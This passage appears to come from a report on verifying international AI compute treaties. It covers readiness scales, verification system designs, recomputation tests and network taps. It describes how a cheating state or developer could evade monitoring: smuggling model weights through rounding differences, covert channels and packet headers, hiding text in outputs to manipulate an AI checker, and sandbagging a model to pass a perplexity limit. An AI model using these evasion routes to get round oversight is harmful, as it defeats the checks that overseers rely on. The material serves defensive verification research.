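| Adversary | Typical attacks | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors | Changing weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in license checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced non-state groups | Extracting keys from a chip's power use or emissions, disturbing its voltage to corrupt a license check | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
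| States | Editing circuits in a specialist laboratory, reverse engineering, sabotaging the design or factory | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Some grades are much clearer when they are given separately for each category of adversary. Nvidia's H100 has signed firmware and secure boot, which can defend against many attacks by commercial actors. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they don't protect the chip's operation from someone who can open the case. A single grade for the H100's security would therefore be wrong for at least one of the three adversaries.

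Ansari's categories rank adversaries mainly by their resources, but in Rahman and Tajdari's tests the evader's knowledge mattered a great deal. Their most successful evader needed only access to the classifier, not a laboratory. A company with a stolen copy of the classifier might do better than a state without one. A grade should therefore specify the adversary's knowledge as well as its resources.

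Testing whether a device can withstand attacks by a state is also difficult. The testers can try only the attacks they have thought of, and no government will volunteer its best methods. Red teams can narrow this gap but can't show that they have found every weakness. Sabotage at the factory is even harder to test for, because comparing one chip with another won't reveal a flaw they all share.

So naming the adversary makes a level more honest, and graders should do it. The level would still leave out confidentiality, manufacturing and acceptance.

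### Adding other scales

Several existing scales cover some of what TRLs omit. Integration readiness levels run from 0, where nobody plans to connect the parts, to 9, where the connected system has been proven in use. At level 7, engineers must have tested each interface under "stressed and anomalous conditions". Checking for this would reveal whether a good sensor and a good classifier had never worked together in a realistic setting. However, an interface that handles faults and overloads can still accept a forged message.

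Some engineers combine technology and integration levels mathematically into a system readiness level. GAO notes that this method has a shorter record of use than TRLs. It also suits treaty verification poorly, because strong parts can raise the combined score even though the prover will attack the weakest part. NASA's practice of rating the whole system at the lowest level among its parts is safer.

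Manufacturing readiness levels run from 1 to 10. At level 8, the product has been made successfully on a pilot production line, and at level 10 it is in full production. If a treaty required a sensor on every AI chip, the parties would need to know whether the sensor could be manufactured at that scale. But the levels don't measure security, so a factory can reach level 10 even if the sensor's design is compromised.

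Security standards come closer than readiness scales to assessing whether a technology can withstand an adversary. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, grades cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and sign messages, on four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence. Level 3 also requires the module to respond when someone opens a cover, for example by erasing its keys. At level 4, the module must detect penetration of its enclosure from any direction and withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures.

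This standard would help a verifier judge whether a sensor could protect its signing key, but not whether the sensor's readings were true. If the prover fed a false current to the probe, a level 4 module would still sign the false reading.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, includes a five-step scale for vulnerability analysis. At every step, evaluators try to break the product themselves, and the strength of the attacker they must consider rises from "basic" to "high". They rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and inside knowledge it needs. These factors describe an adversary much more precisely than Ansari's categories do, and the factor for inside knowledge covers what Rahman and Tajdari found.

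Even so, a product can pass the top step with known weaknesses if exploiting them would take more capability than a "high" attacker has. The certificate also applies only to a specific version of the product, used under stated assumptions. If the maker assumes that the building is secure, the evaluation may leave out the attacks that a treaty verifier fears most. A rival state would have to read those assumptions and decide whether it trusted the laboratory before relying on a certificate.

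Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits rather than devices. Their four AI assurance levels describe how much an auditor's conclusion about an AI company can support:

- **Level 1:** auditors largely accept the company's statements. They can find obvious failures but not intentional concealment.
- **Level 2:** auditors gather direct evidence over months, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.
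- **Level 3:** auditors have full access and monitor the company for years. They can detect most concealment, provided that the monitoring equipment works as intended.
- **Level 4:** auditors assume that well-resourced opponents will exploit every chance to cheat, and red teams attack the verification mechanisms themselves.

Brundage and colleagues had treaties in mind for level 4 and mention agreements between the United States and China as a possible use. Unlike TRLs, their scale lists what an audit at each level cannot detect and, at the higher levels, automatically revokes a certification's grade when something important changes. Its main drawback is that they considered level 4 infeasible at the time of writing and level 3 at least very difficult, so for now the scale is more useful as a target than as a measurement. It also doesn't tell engineers which component to improve.

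None of these scales measures whether both states would accept a mechanism. Other industries have tried to score acceptance separately from technical readiness. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) adds five levels of regulatory readiness, starting with access to the approval process, and five of market readiness to the technical levels. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), from a working group of US space and intelligence agencies, scores trust on a second axis beside readiness.

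A treaty would need at least two trust scores for each device, because the parties may judge the same device differently. The United States might trust a sensor made by an American company while China suspects a hidden backdoor. Averaging their scores would be meaningless, since either state can refuse the device.

### One mechanism on several scales

The table below applies these scales to Gargiulo and Kulp's method, a classifier that uses the verifier's power probe. The scores are estimates based on their published results. No certification body has assessed the method.

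| Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, cooperative operator | 4 | The probe, recorder and classifier worked together on one chip in a laboratory |
| TRL, hostile state | 3 | The tests covered four software disguises but no attack on the probe |
| Integration readiness | 1 | The need for a protected connection to the verifier is clear, but there is no detailed design |
| Manufacturing readiness | 1 | The probe is on sale, but nobody has designed a sealed treaty version for production |
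| FIPS 140-3 | No level | The prototype has no cryptographic module to sign its readings |
| Common Criteria vulnerability analysis | No level | No laboratory has evaluated a defined product |
| AI assurance levels | Could contribute to level 3 | At level 3, auditors may assume that the monitoring works; at level 4, a red team would have to attack the probe |
| Regulatory readiness | Below the first stage | No treaty body exists that could approve it |

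The cooperative TRL of 4 makes the method look almost halfway to use. The lower rows show that most of the remaining work is on the equipment around the classifier: a sealed probe, a way to sign its readings, and a connection the operator can't redirect. Funding a more accurate classifier would not improve any of those scores.

Some low scores matter more than others. A laboratory prototype normally has no FIPS level, and engineers could add a certified signing module later. The lack of any attack testing on the probe is more serious, because the method's main advantage over the chip's own readings is its independence from the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp say the regulator would probably need to monitor the probe on site continuously. If so, the method would depend on access that the prover might refuse, however well the probe performed.

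Even the full set of scores doesn't give the probability that a hidden training run would escape detection. The closest figure is the 48 to 88 percent detection rate for the hardest disguise, before the extra rule was added, and it comes from five-second recordings of a single chip. Every recording of training also contained at least one complete update of the model's weights, the phase that makes training easiest to recognize. A verifier who sampled a data center at random could not count on capturing a complete update.

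## Design studies and the capabilities they say must be demonstrated

A sensor or classifier can't verify a treaty on its own, so researchers have also published designs for whole verification systems. Three are detailed enough to yield a list of capabilities that engineers would have to demonstrate. They come from Baker and colleagues, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Naci Cankaya of MIRI, who wrote the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A design study can show that a scheme would verify the rule if every part worked as described, but it can't show that the parts work. The most useful part of a design for a roadmap is its assumptions, because engineers still have to show that each one holds.

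### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues worked backward from the conclusion a verifier wants to reach. They adapted a framework from the IAEA and checked their results with 18 expert interviews. In their framework, the prover declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it ran on them. The verifier then has four subgoals:

1. Confirm that the declarations are accurate, so that the declared models and outputs really came from the declared work.
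2. Confirm that the declared work obeys the rule.
3. Confirm that the known clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Confirm that there are no hidden clusters.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the example rule allows with approval and monitoring. The verifier would check that this run produced the declared model, that the developer had approval, that the same chips weren't also training another model, and that no secret site was training one. If all four claims are true, the state can't have committed a large violation.

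However, a cheater could spread a violation over several subgoals. A developer could do 6 × 10²³ FLOP of a training run secretly in a declared cluster and another 6 × 10²³ at a hidden site. Neither part exceeds the 10²⁴ limit, but the whole run does. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as checking each subgoal against half the limit. A milestone for the example rule would then be to detect a hidden run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

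Baker and colleagues' design may not be precise enough to verify compliance with the example limit of 10²⁴ operations. It covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. They warn that methods based on sampling and estimates may not distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise.

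### Six layers of evidence

In this design, a "layer" is a set of similar mechanisms that together cover all four subgoals. Baker and colleagues propose six layers so that a verifier doesn't have to depend on one kind of evidence.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. The chips would run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate stating what code and data produced each model. To deal with hidden clusters, the chips could also refuse to run forbidden work. The research priorities for this layer are:

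- software that identifies models and data even when the prover disguises them
- a way to compare a scanned chip with its published design
- openly available, heavily tested designs for the security features
- adoption of those designs by the leading chipmakers

Mistakes in this layer would be expensive, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand attacks by a capable state, so they also consider devices outside the chips, which engineers can design for security alone.

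Another layer would use network taps to log a random sample of the data passing between chips, which the verifier would compare with what the declared work should have produced. Engineers would need to build suitable taps and write software that can confirm from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. They would also need "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides help to secure. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, and the prover would control what information leaves the room.

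The third hardware layer combines recomputation with analog sensors, such as power meters. Recomputation tests the declarations, and the sensors are meant to detect computing that the declarations don't explain. A declared job that runs more slowly than it should would be one warning sign, because the chips may be doing something else at the same time. Research priorities include better predictions of how fast a job should run and how much power it should use, and tests for data and code that a prover has designed to evade partial recomputation. The hardware priorities are the sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures.

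The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They need little new technology. Baker and colleagues list no research priorities for them, partly because their study was unclassified.

They call the six layers "largely independent", a property that would greatly help a verifier. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5 percent of the time. But the tap and sensor layers would probably both analyze their evidence on trusted clusters, so a prover that compromised those clusters could defeat both layers. A roadmap should therefore include a test of whether the layers fail independently.

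Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that a prover could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

### A data center that both sides trust

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. It also assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that the treaty covers this work.

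In the proposed system, equipment in the prover's data centers produces cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of the data, like those from network taps, that keep the prover from changing it later without detection. The prover then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data center that the parties have built and secured together. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments and test whether the work followed the rule. Both the prover and the verifier receive the result, but the prover can keep its models secret and the verifier its tests.

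The commitments could come from the confidential computing already available on some leading AI chips, or from new equipment in the data center's network, with enclosures and inspections to ensure that no traffic takes another route. States could also use both, so that a flaw in one would not disable the whole system.

The Oxford Martin team thinks the version based on existing chips could be rolled out quickly, while Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to break current confidential computing. They disagree less than it seems, because the Oxford Martin team's research list includes testing this technology against extremely sophisticated attacks. Until someone does that testing, the network version is the stronger option for an agreement between rivals, although its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown.

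The list has six other items. Engineers need to build the network equipment, collect methods for inspecting and monitoring hardware, and plan a neutral data center that could resist attack by any party. Researchers should also find out whether states can verify existing hardware or would have to manufacture new hardware jointly, and develop more tests for training data, code and outputs. The most unusual item is a data center in a shipping container. Inspectors would verify it, and a military could then move it to a secret location while monitoring continued. A treaty that exempted military computing would not need this capability.

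The neutral data center may be the hardest part to demonstrate. It would handle some of both states' most valuable secrets, so a single intrusion could do great damage.

### Cankaya's system, step by step

Cankaya's design tries to avoid any computer that both sides must trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering the visible layout. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Each side therefore uses its own computers and checks the other's results. The only components that both must trust are simple ones without digital logic, such as optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber and which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

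Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Readers can follow the design by tracing one request to a chatbot.

In the capture step, the request enters an isolated group of AI servers, which might contain a few hundred chips. A network tap sits on the connection between this group and the outside world. The chatbot's answer leaves through the same connection, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap computes a fingerprint for each batch of data without interpreting it.

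**Commitment.** The tap sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover an identical copy, which the prover compares with fingerprints it computes from its own record of the traffic. If they match, the tap's messages contained nothing else. The prover also passes the signal through equipment that converts it from light to electricity and back, which removes any information hidden in the light itself. The prover keeps the original traffic and can add a manifest listing which fingerprints belong to which request or file.

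Days or months later, the verifier challenges the prover on a random selection of fingerprints. The prover must enter the matching traffic into an "auditing environment", a sealed set of computers inside the prover's data center. The prover fails the challenge if the traffic is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint.

Recomputation takes place in an auditing environment with at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the chatbot's work. Within a cluster, a simple, secure processor gives the request to a powerful AI machine but withholds the declared answer, so the machine can't fake a match even if someone has tampered with it. The secure processor then compares the results, and other software checks whether the work obeyed the rule.

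**Limited disclosure.** The three clusters compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the environment only if all three agree. If they find no problem, the verifier may receive only the fingerprints it asked about. If they find a violation, it may receive the fingerprints of the suspicious data. A disagreement leads to an investigation. The verifier's cluster could disagree on purpose to leak information one bit at a time, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

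Unlike the Oxford Martin design, this one never moves confidential data out of the prover's facility, even in encrypted form. But it requires an auditing environment in every monitored data center, and the prover must guard each one against leaks. Cankaya leaves open whether states would prefer fewer, shared environments.

### How much to recompute

Rerunning every request would require about as much computing as the original work, so the system depends on random samples. Suppose the auditing environment recomputes one output in 10,000, and a violation affects 50,000 outputs. Each of those outputs has a 99.99 percent chance of escaping the sample. The chance of catching at least one is

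1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3 percent.

The verifier would recompute about five of the forbidden outputs on average and needs to catch only one. For a smaller violation of 5,000 forbidden outputs, the chance of detection falls to 39 percent.

In a data center of any size, 3,000 checks that find no false outputs show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of outputs are false. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent would still be 17 million requests. In that fleet, 3,000 checks a day would have less than a 1 percent chance of catching a violation that affected 50,000 of the day's outputs. Checking one output in 10,000 would take 1.7 million recomputations a day. The parties have to decide how many forbidden outputs would matter before engineers can decide how large an auditing environment to build.

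Cankaya's backup plan would replace the auditing environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. By the same calculation as before, 1.7 million proofs a day at that speed would occupy nearly 16,000 chips, or 8 percent of the fleet. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

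The 99.3 percent figure also assumes that the software recognizes every violation it examines. The chance of detection would again be 39 percent if the software recognized only one in ten, and zero if the forbidden outputs never passed through the tap.

### From assumptions to milestones

The whole calculation therefore depends on the taps capturing all the traffic. A prover might add a hidden cable, or send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such channels below about a kilobit per second than to eliminate them.

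Whether that is good enough depends on what the cheater needs to send out. At one kilobit per second, copying out a model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take about 25 years. But the same channel could carry nearly two million words of English a day, enough for someone to make heavy secret use of a model that stayed inside. The milestone should therefore set a maximum leak rate for each rule, and a red team with full access to the building should try to exceed it.

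Even a perfect tap records only traffic, and a computation may produce very little of it. An isolated group of 300 H100s could reach the example limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three months without exchanging any training data with other groups. Cankaya's worked example follows a chatbot request because that is the easier case. To monitor training, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around a larger cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it.

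The verifier would also need to account for the chips' time by comparing the work it has confirmed with the work the hardware could have done. Cankaya treats this as a supporting mechanism. A suitable milestone would be finding a training job of known size that a red team has hidden among ordinary work. The verifier could also fill a machine's memory with random data and check that it is all still there, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

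Recomputation also assumes that an honest prover's results can be reproduced. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The milestone is for a different machine to reproduce the original output exactly from that record. Without an exact match, a cheater could hide information in the small differences. The prover would also have to explain the rest of the outgoing traffic, such as file transfers and remote logins, and Cankaya asks engineers how feasible that is.

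Faults will still occur when no one is cheating. With 1.7 million recomputations a day, an error rate of one in a million would cause about two false alarms daily. The treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every false alarm as cheating, but a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions if the verifier dismissed every alarm. Before relying on the system, the parties need to measure how often ordinary faults occur and agree on how to investigate alarms that those faults don't explain.

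The design assumes continuous physical security. Cameras, sensors or guards must watch who enters and what equipment they touch, because a state could practice its attacks on a replica before trying them on the real system. The design also assumes that inspectors already know where the data centers are, so it covers three of the four subgoals and leaves the fourth, finding hidden clusters, to other mechanisms such as chip registries and intelligence.

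### How the list changes with the rule

A treaty that limited only training FLOP would need less than Cankaya's full system. The verifier would have to measure the total amount of computing and rule out hidden runs, but wouldn't have to know the content of model outputs. Cankaya considers such totals too coarse because they don't show whether a state is using AI for forbidden purposes. If a treaty allowed only approved models, the verifier would have to identify the model behind each sampled output. If it banned uses such as fraud, the verifier would need software to interpret the outputs, and if that software were an AI, the prover might hide text in the outputs to manipulate it.

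A newer kind of limit would again change which capabilities must be demonstrated. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, following a proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

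Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability, *p*, to each piece of text that comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, *L*, and the perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model that gave every correct piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models score lower, so the limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

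A perplexity limit is attractive because perplexity measures the result of training, so the limit would account for improvements in algorithms. Those improvements make a FLOP limit looser over time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar point from a member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal is for companies and doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If states adopted such a limit, the verifier would find it harder to make sure the measurement was meaningful than to run it. Sixteen H100s could test a trillion-parameter model on ten million pieces of text in about an hour.

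Perplexity applies to the base model, the version that exists before reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model further by rewarding good answers. The verifier would have to test that version and would need evidence that the deployed model came from it, so it would still have to check the training history.

Two states would also need to measure loss on a text that both accepted and that neither side's developers had used in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. A rival state couldn't inspect that sample without seeing OpenAI's code. The measurements would also need to be precise, because monthly changes in loss are small. Cotra and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February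 2026, or about 0.013 a month.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could evade a limit on how low a model's perplexity can be by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z appeared, which would raise its perplexity. The verifier would need tests that could expose such deliberate weakness, whereas most AI tests assume that developers want a high score. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be useful, though less so than other ways of slowing AI development.

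In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. That gain can be large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

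If Kaplan is right, a verifier would have to measure reinforcement learning as well, or test the finished model's abilities directly. Reinforcement learning could be difficult to measure from outside because much of it consists of generating answers and scoring them, so its power use can resemble that of ordinary inference.

Pachocki proposes that developers stop at each perplexity limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to continue. The verifier would then also have to judge whether developers had met that condition. It would still have to look for secret models, since it can't measure the perplexity of a model it doesn't know about. A perplexity limit would therefore add to the capabilities the verifier needs.

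### The capabilities each design needs

All three designs need physical monitoring and a method for testing confidential data, and both sides must accept them. Any treaty also needs a way to check for hidden data centers. Work on these three capabilities would be useful whichever design states chose. Secure AI chips are a riskier investment, because Cankaya's design doesn't use them and the other two offer alternatives.

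| Capability to demonstrate | Baker and colleagues | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find hidden data centers or diverted chips | Yes | Yes, partly through intelligence | Left to other mechanisms |
| Keep all of a cluster's outside traffic on monitored cables | For the tap layer | For the network version | Yes |
| Record or fingerprint traffic without leaking secrets | For the tap layer | For the network version | Yes |
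| Protect security features inside AI chips from a state | For the on-chip layer | For the confidential computing version | No |
| Reproduce declared work on other machines | For the sensor layer | Probably, for the network version | Yes, exactly |
| Account for all of the chips' computing time | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a supporting mechanism |
| Test confidential data securely | On trusted clusters | In a neutral data center | On separate clusters for each side |
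| Inspect and monitor equipment on site | Yes | Yes, continuously | Yes, continuously |
| Distinguish faults from cheating | Yes | Yes, perhaps with human judgment | Yes, with an agreed procedure |
| Measure perplexity and detect deliberate weakness | Only for a perplexity limit | Only for a perplexity limit | Only for a perplexity limit |

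## Bench tests and progress reports on components

Designs for verification systems assume that a verifier can reproduce declared work, fingerprint a data center's traffic and check that nothing is hidden in memory. Engineers have tested parts of all three on real hardware. Recomputation is the most advanced, with one researcher reproducing the arithmetic of commercial AI chips down to the last bit. Fingerprinting keeps up with a fast network link only when the packets are large. Memory wiping has worked on a hobbyist's computer, but the times quoted for AI servers are projections.

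### Why a rerun gives different digits

Recomputation depends on honest work giving the same result twice, and rounding can prevent that. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip splits its sums among many small circuits, and the split depends on the software and the workload.

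Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the verifier accepted near matches, a cheating prover could hide about 0.1 bit of information in each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model produces. In a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case because it assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the prover controls every output. Even a much smaller leak would defeat a system that relies on controlling what leaves the building.

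### Exact recomputation

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of the variation in inference results on Nvidia chips is predictable. Some programs let different parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and nobody can repeat that order reliably. Far more often the order is fixed but depends on conditions such as the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

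Cankaya rented Nvidia chips from two cloud companies and ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on them. The tests used two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or turning on their settings for repeatable results. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Under the same conditions, repeated runs matched exactly, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exceptions came from certain routines for unpacking compressed weights, which added numbers in a way that isn't repeatable. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave repeatable results with one unpacking routine but not with another.

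The conditions have to match closely. Moving from version 11.8 to version 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. Of the conditions the prover would have to record, only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

A verifier might not own the same chips or might not trust them, so Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary processor. Nvidia's circuits approximate functions such as exponentials. To copy one of these approximations, Cankaya fed the chip every possible 32-bit input and stored the outputs in a four-gigabyte table.

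The emulator's main test used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another. For the feed-forward part, the emulator matched every intermediate number on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S chips. For the attention part, Cankaya compared 71 million numbers from a 4,000-token prompt and found no differences. Cankaya also checked a full pass through the model.

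This is strong evidence for one of the assumptions behind tap-and-recompute designs, at least for inference. It also means a verifier could check a prover's Nvidia chips without using any Nvidia chips. The prover wouldn't have to store all the intermediate numbers. It could store a fingerprint of one block of numbers near the end of the computation, such as the last layer's values for the last token, because any earlier change would almost certainly change that fingerprint.

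Emulation is slow, however, so the number of processors it needs depends heavily on the size of the sample. Cankaya considers a verifier that checks 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The raw arithmetic would occupy three server processors, and the emulator's overhead would raise that to at least 30. At the same rate, the 1.7 million daily checks that a fleet of 200,000 chips might need would occupy about 16,000 processors. For a sample that large, the verifier would probably want its own AI chips.

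Cankaya also suggests that rounding could reveal undeclared work, because adding a secret request to a batch can change the digits of the declared ones. The results only partly support this. When the models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the digits. When they generated text, some neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical digits, although this became rarer as the text grew longer. A prover could therefore add some secret requests without changing the digits. Software that gives the same digits for every batch size, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses for its V4 model, would remove the clue. Cankaya notes that a treaty could require software that preserves this clue.

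The biggest gap is training, which the example rule limits to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cankaya tested only inference. Training involves extra steps, and common software for some of them uses the unrepeatable kind of addition. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya writes that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. But nobody has yet demonstrated that an outside verifier can reproduce a large training run bit for bit.

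Two narrower gaps look easier to close. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips, although other researchers have profiled AMD's in a similar way. It also can't yet run mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models have this design. Cankaya inspected the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacked. Several such models also gave repeatable results on real chips in tests with about 120,000 tokens of text.

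### Recomputation that tolerates rounding

DiFR, a method from 2025, tests whether a rerun differs from the original run by more than rounding can explain. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token from the probabilities it has calculated. If the verifier reruns the model with the same random numbers, the model should pick the same token almost every time, because rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied.

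One version, Token-DiFR, needs only the output and the random numbers from the prover. The other, Activation-DiFR, also needs a compressed sample of the model's internal values. In tests, Activation-DiFR needed only two output tokens to detect almost perfectly that someone had replaced a model with a copy whose weights were compressed to four bits each. Across six combinations of models and settings, it matched the accuracy of earlier methods while sending 25 to 75 percent less data.

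DiFR is easier to introduce than exact matching because the prover doesn't have to record every condition that affects rounding. It works well for catching a prover that runs a different model from the one it declared. But any tolerance leaves some room for hidden messages, so exact matching is better for stopping a prover from sending out stolen weights or secret results.

### The gateway device and its cost

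A tap that only fingerprints traffic would miss messages that a prover could hide in packet headers. The sender can freely choose the values of some header fields, such as a connection's starting sequence number. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers before the packet leaves.

Whoever chose the random numbers could also use them to send messages, so the prover and the verifier would generate them together. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither side can control the result. The gateway also holds packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

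A prover could still send a few bits by pretending a chip had failed partway through an answer. About 96 chips a day would fail in a 200,000-chip data center, according to Cankaya and colleagues. The point where an 8,000-token answer breaks off can encode up to 13 bits, so false failures at the normal rate would leak only about a thousand bits a day. The 40 megabits per second hidden in model outputs is billions of times larger, which is why the gateway depends on progress in exact recomputation.

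Nobody has reported building the gateway. So far, Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the design in Python at 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. A demonstration version could consist of one AI server, one gateway built around a reprogrammable chip, and one verification server. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labor. That estimate doesn't cover the work needed after the demonstration, when specialists in network and physical security would have to attack the device and the parties would have to fix the weaknesses they found.

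Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can be added to existing data centers at different levels of the network. The level largely determines the cost. At the boundary, there is little traffic to tap. If each token travels in a 200-byte packet, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second send out 640 gigabits per second, which seven 100-gigabit links could carry. If a finished tap cost $50,000, seven would cost $350,000, less than 0.01 percent of the $6 billion that the chips would cost at $30,000 each. A real data center would need spare capacity and links for other traffic, but boundary taps would still be a small expense. Taps on the links between racks would cost far more, because a large data center can have more than 10,000 of those links.

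### Fingerprinting traffic at full speed

A tap has to fingerprint traffic as fast as it arrives. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm developing verification equipment, tested this on a 400-gigabit link in *Network Traffic Hashing*. One server generated artificial traffic, and another, with 32 processor cores, received and fingerprinted it. The table shows how the three main types of algorithm performed.

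| Packet size | AES-GMAC and SipHash | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 512 bytes | Fell behind | Fell behind |
| 1,500 bytes | Kept up | Fell behind |
| 4,096 bytes | Kept up, with fewer cores | Fell behind |
| 9,000 bytes | Kept up | Kept up |

Amodo Design considers packets of 1,500 bytes and above realistic, which is reasonable for links inside an AI data center. At the boundary, however, a chatbot may send its answer one token at a time in packets of about 200 bytes, and the server would probably lose data at that size. If a tap misses packets, inspectors can't use it to show that everything was recorded. Splitting the traffic among more servers would help, and Amodo Design thinks 64 cores might be enough for 512-byte packets.

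AES-GMAC and SipHash protect against forgery only if the forger doesn't know their secret key. The design by Cankaya and colleagues requires the prover to check the tap's messages, so the prover would need the key and might then be able to create false traffic that matched a recorded fingerprint. BLAKE3 doesn't depend on a secret key, but it kept up only with the largest packets.

Grouping packets could solve both problems. When Amodo Design tested the algorithms without a network, BLAKE3 reached 400 gigabits per second on pieces of data larger than about four kilobytes. Cankaya and colleagues already planned to compute one fingerprint for a group of packets, so a tap could collect 20 or more small packets before fingerprinting them together. Amodo Design hasn't tested this on live traffic.

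One server per link might be acceptable at the boundary, but not on 10,000 internal links. As a cheaper alternative, Amodo Design tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. It reached only about 162 gigabits per second because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. The firm now expects that some verification plans will need reprogrammable or custom chips, but it has not yet tested either. A version for internal links is the more important one to develop because those links matter most for detecting hidden training. Link speeds are also rising, with 1.6-terabit equipment arriving in 2026.

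Verifiers also have to decide exactly what to fingerprint. The same answer can travel in different packets, depending on how the network divides it. Unless the prover can reconstruct the original packets, a correct recomputation might not match the recorded fingerprint. Amodo Design calls this the most important open question in its work on traffic.

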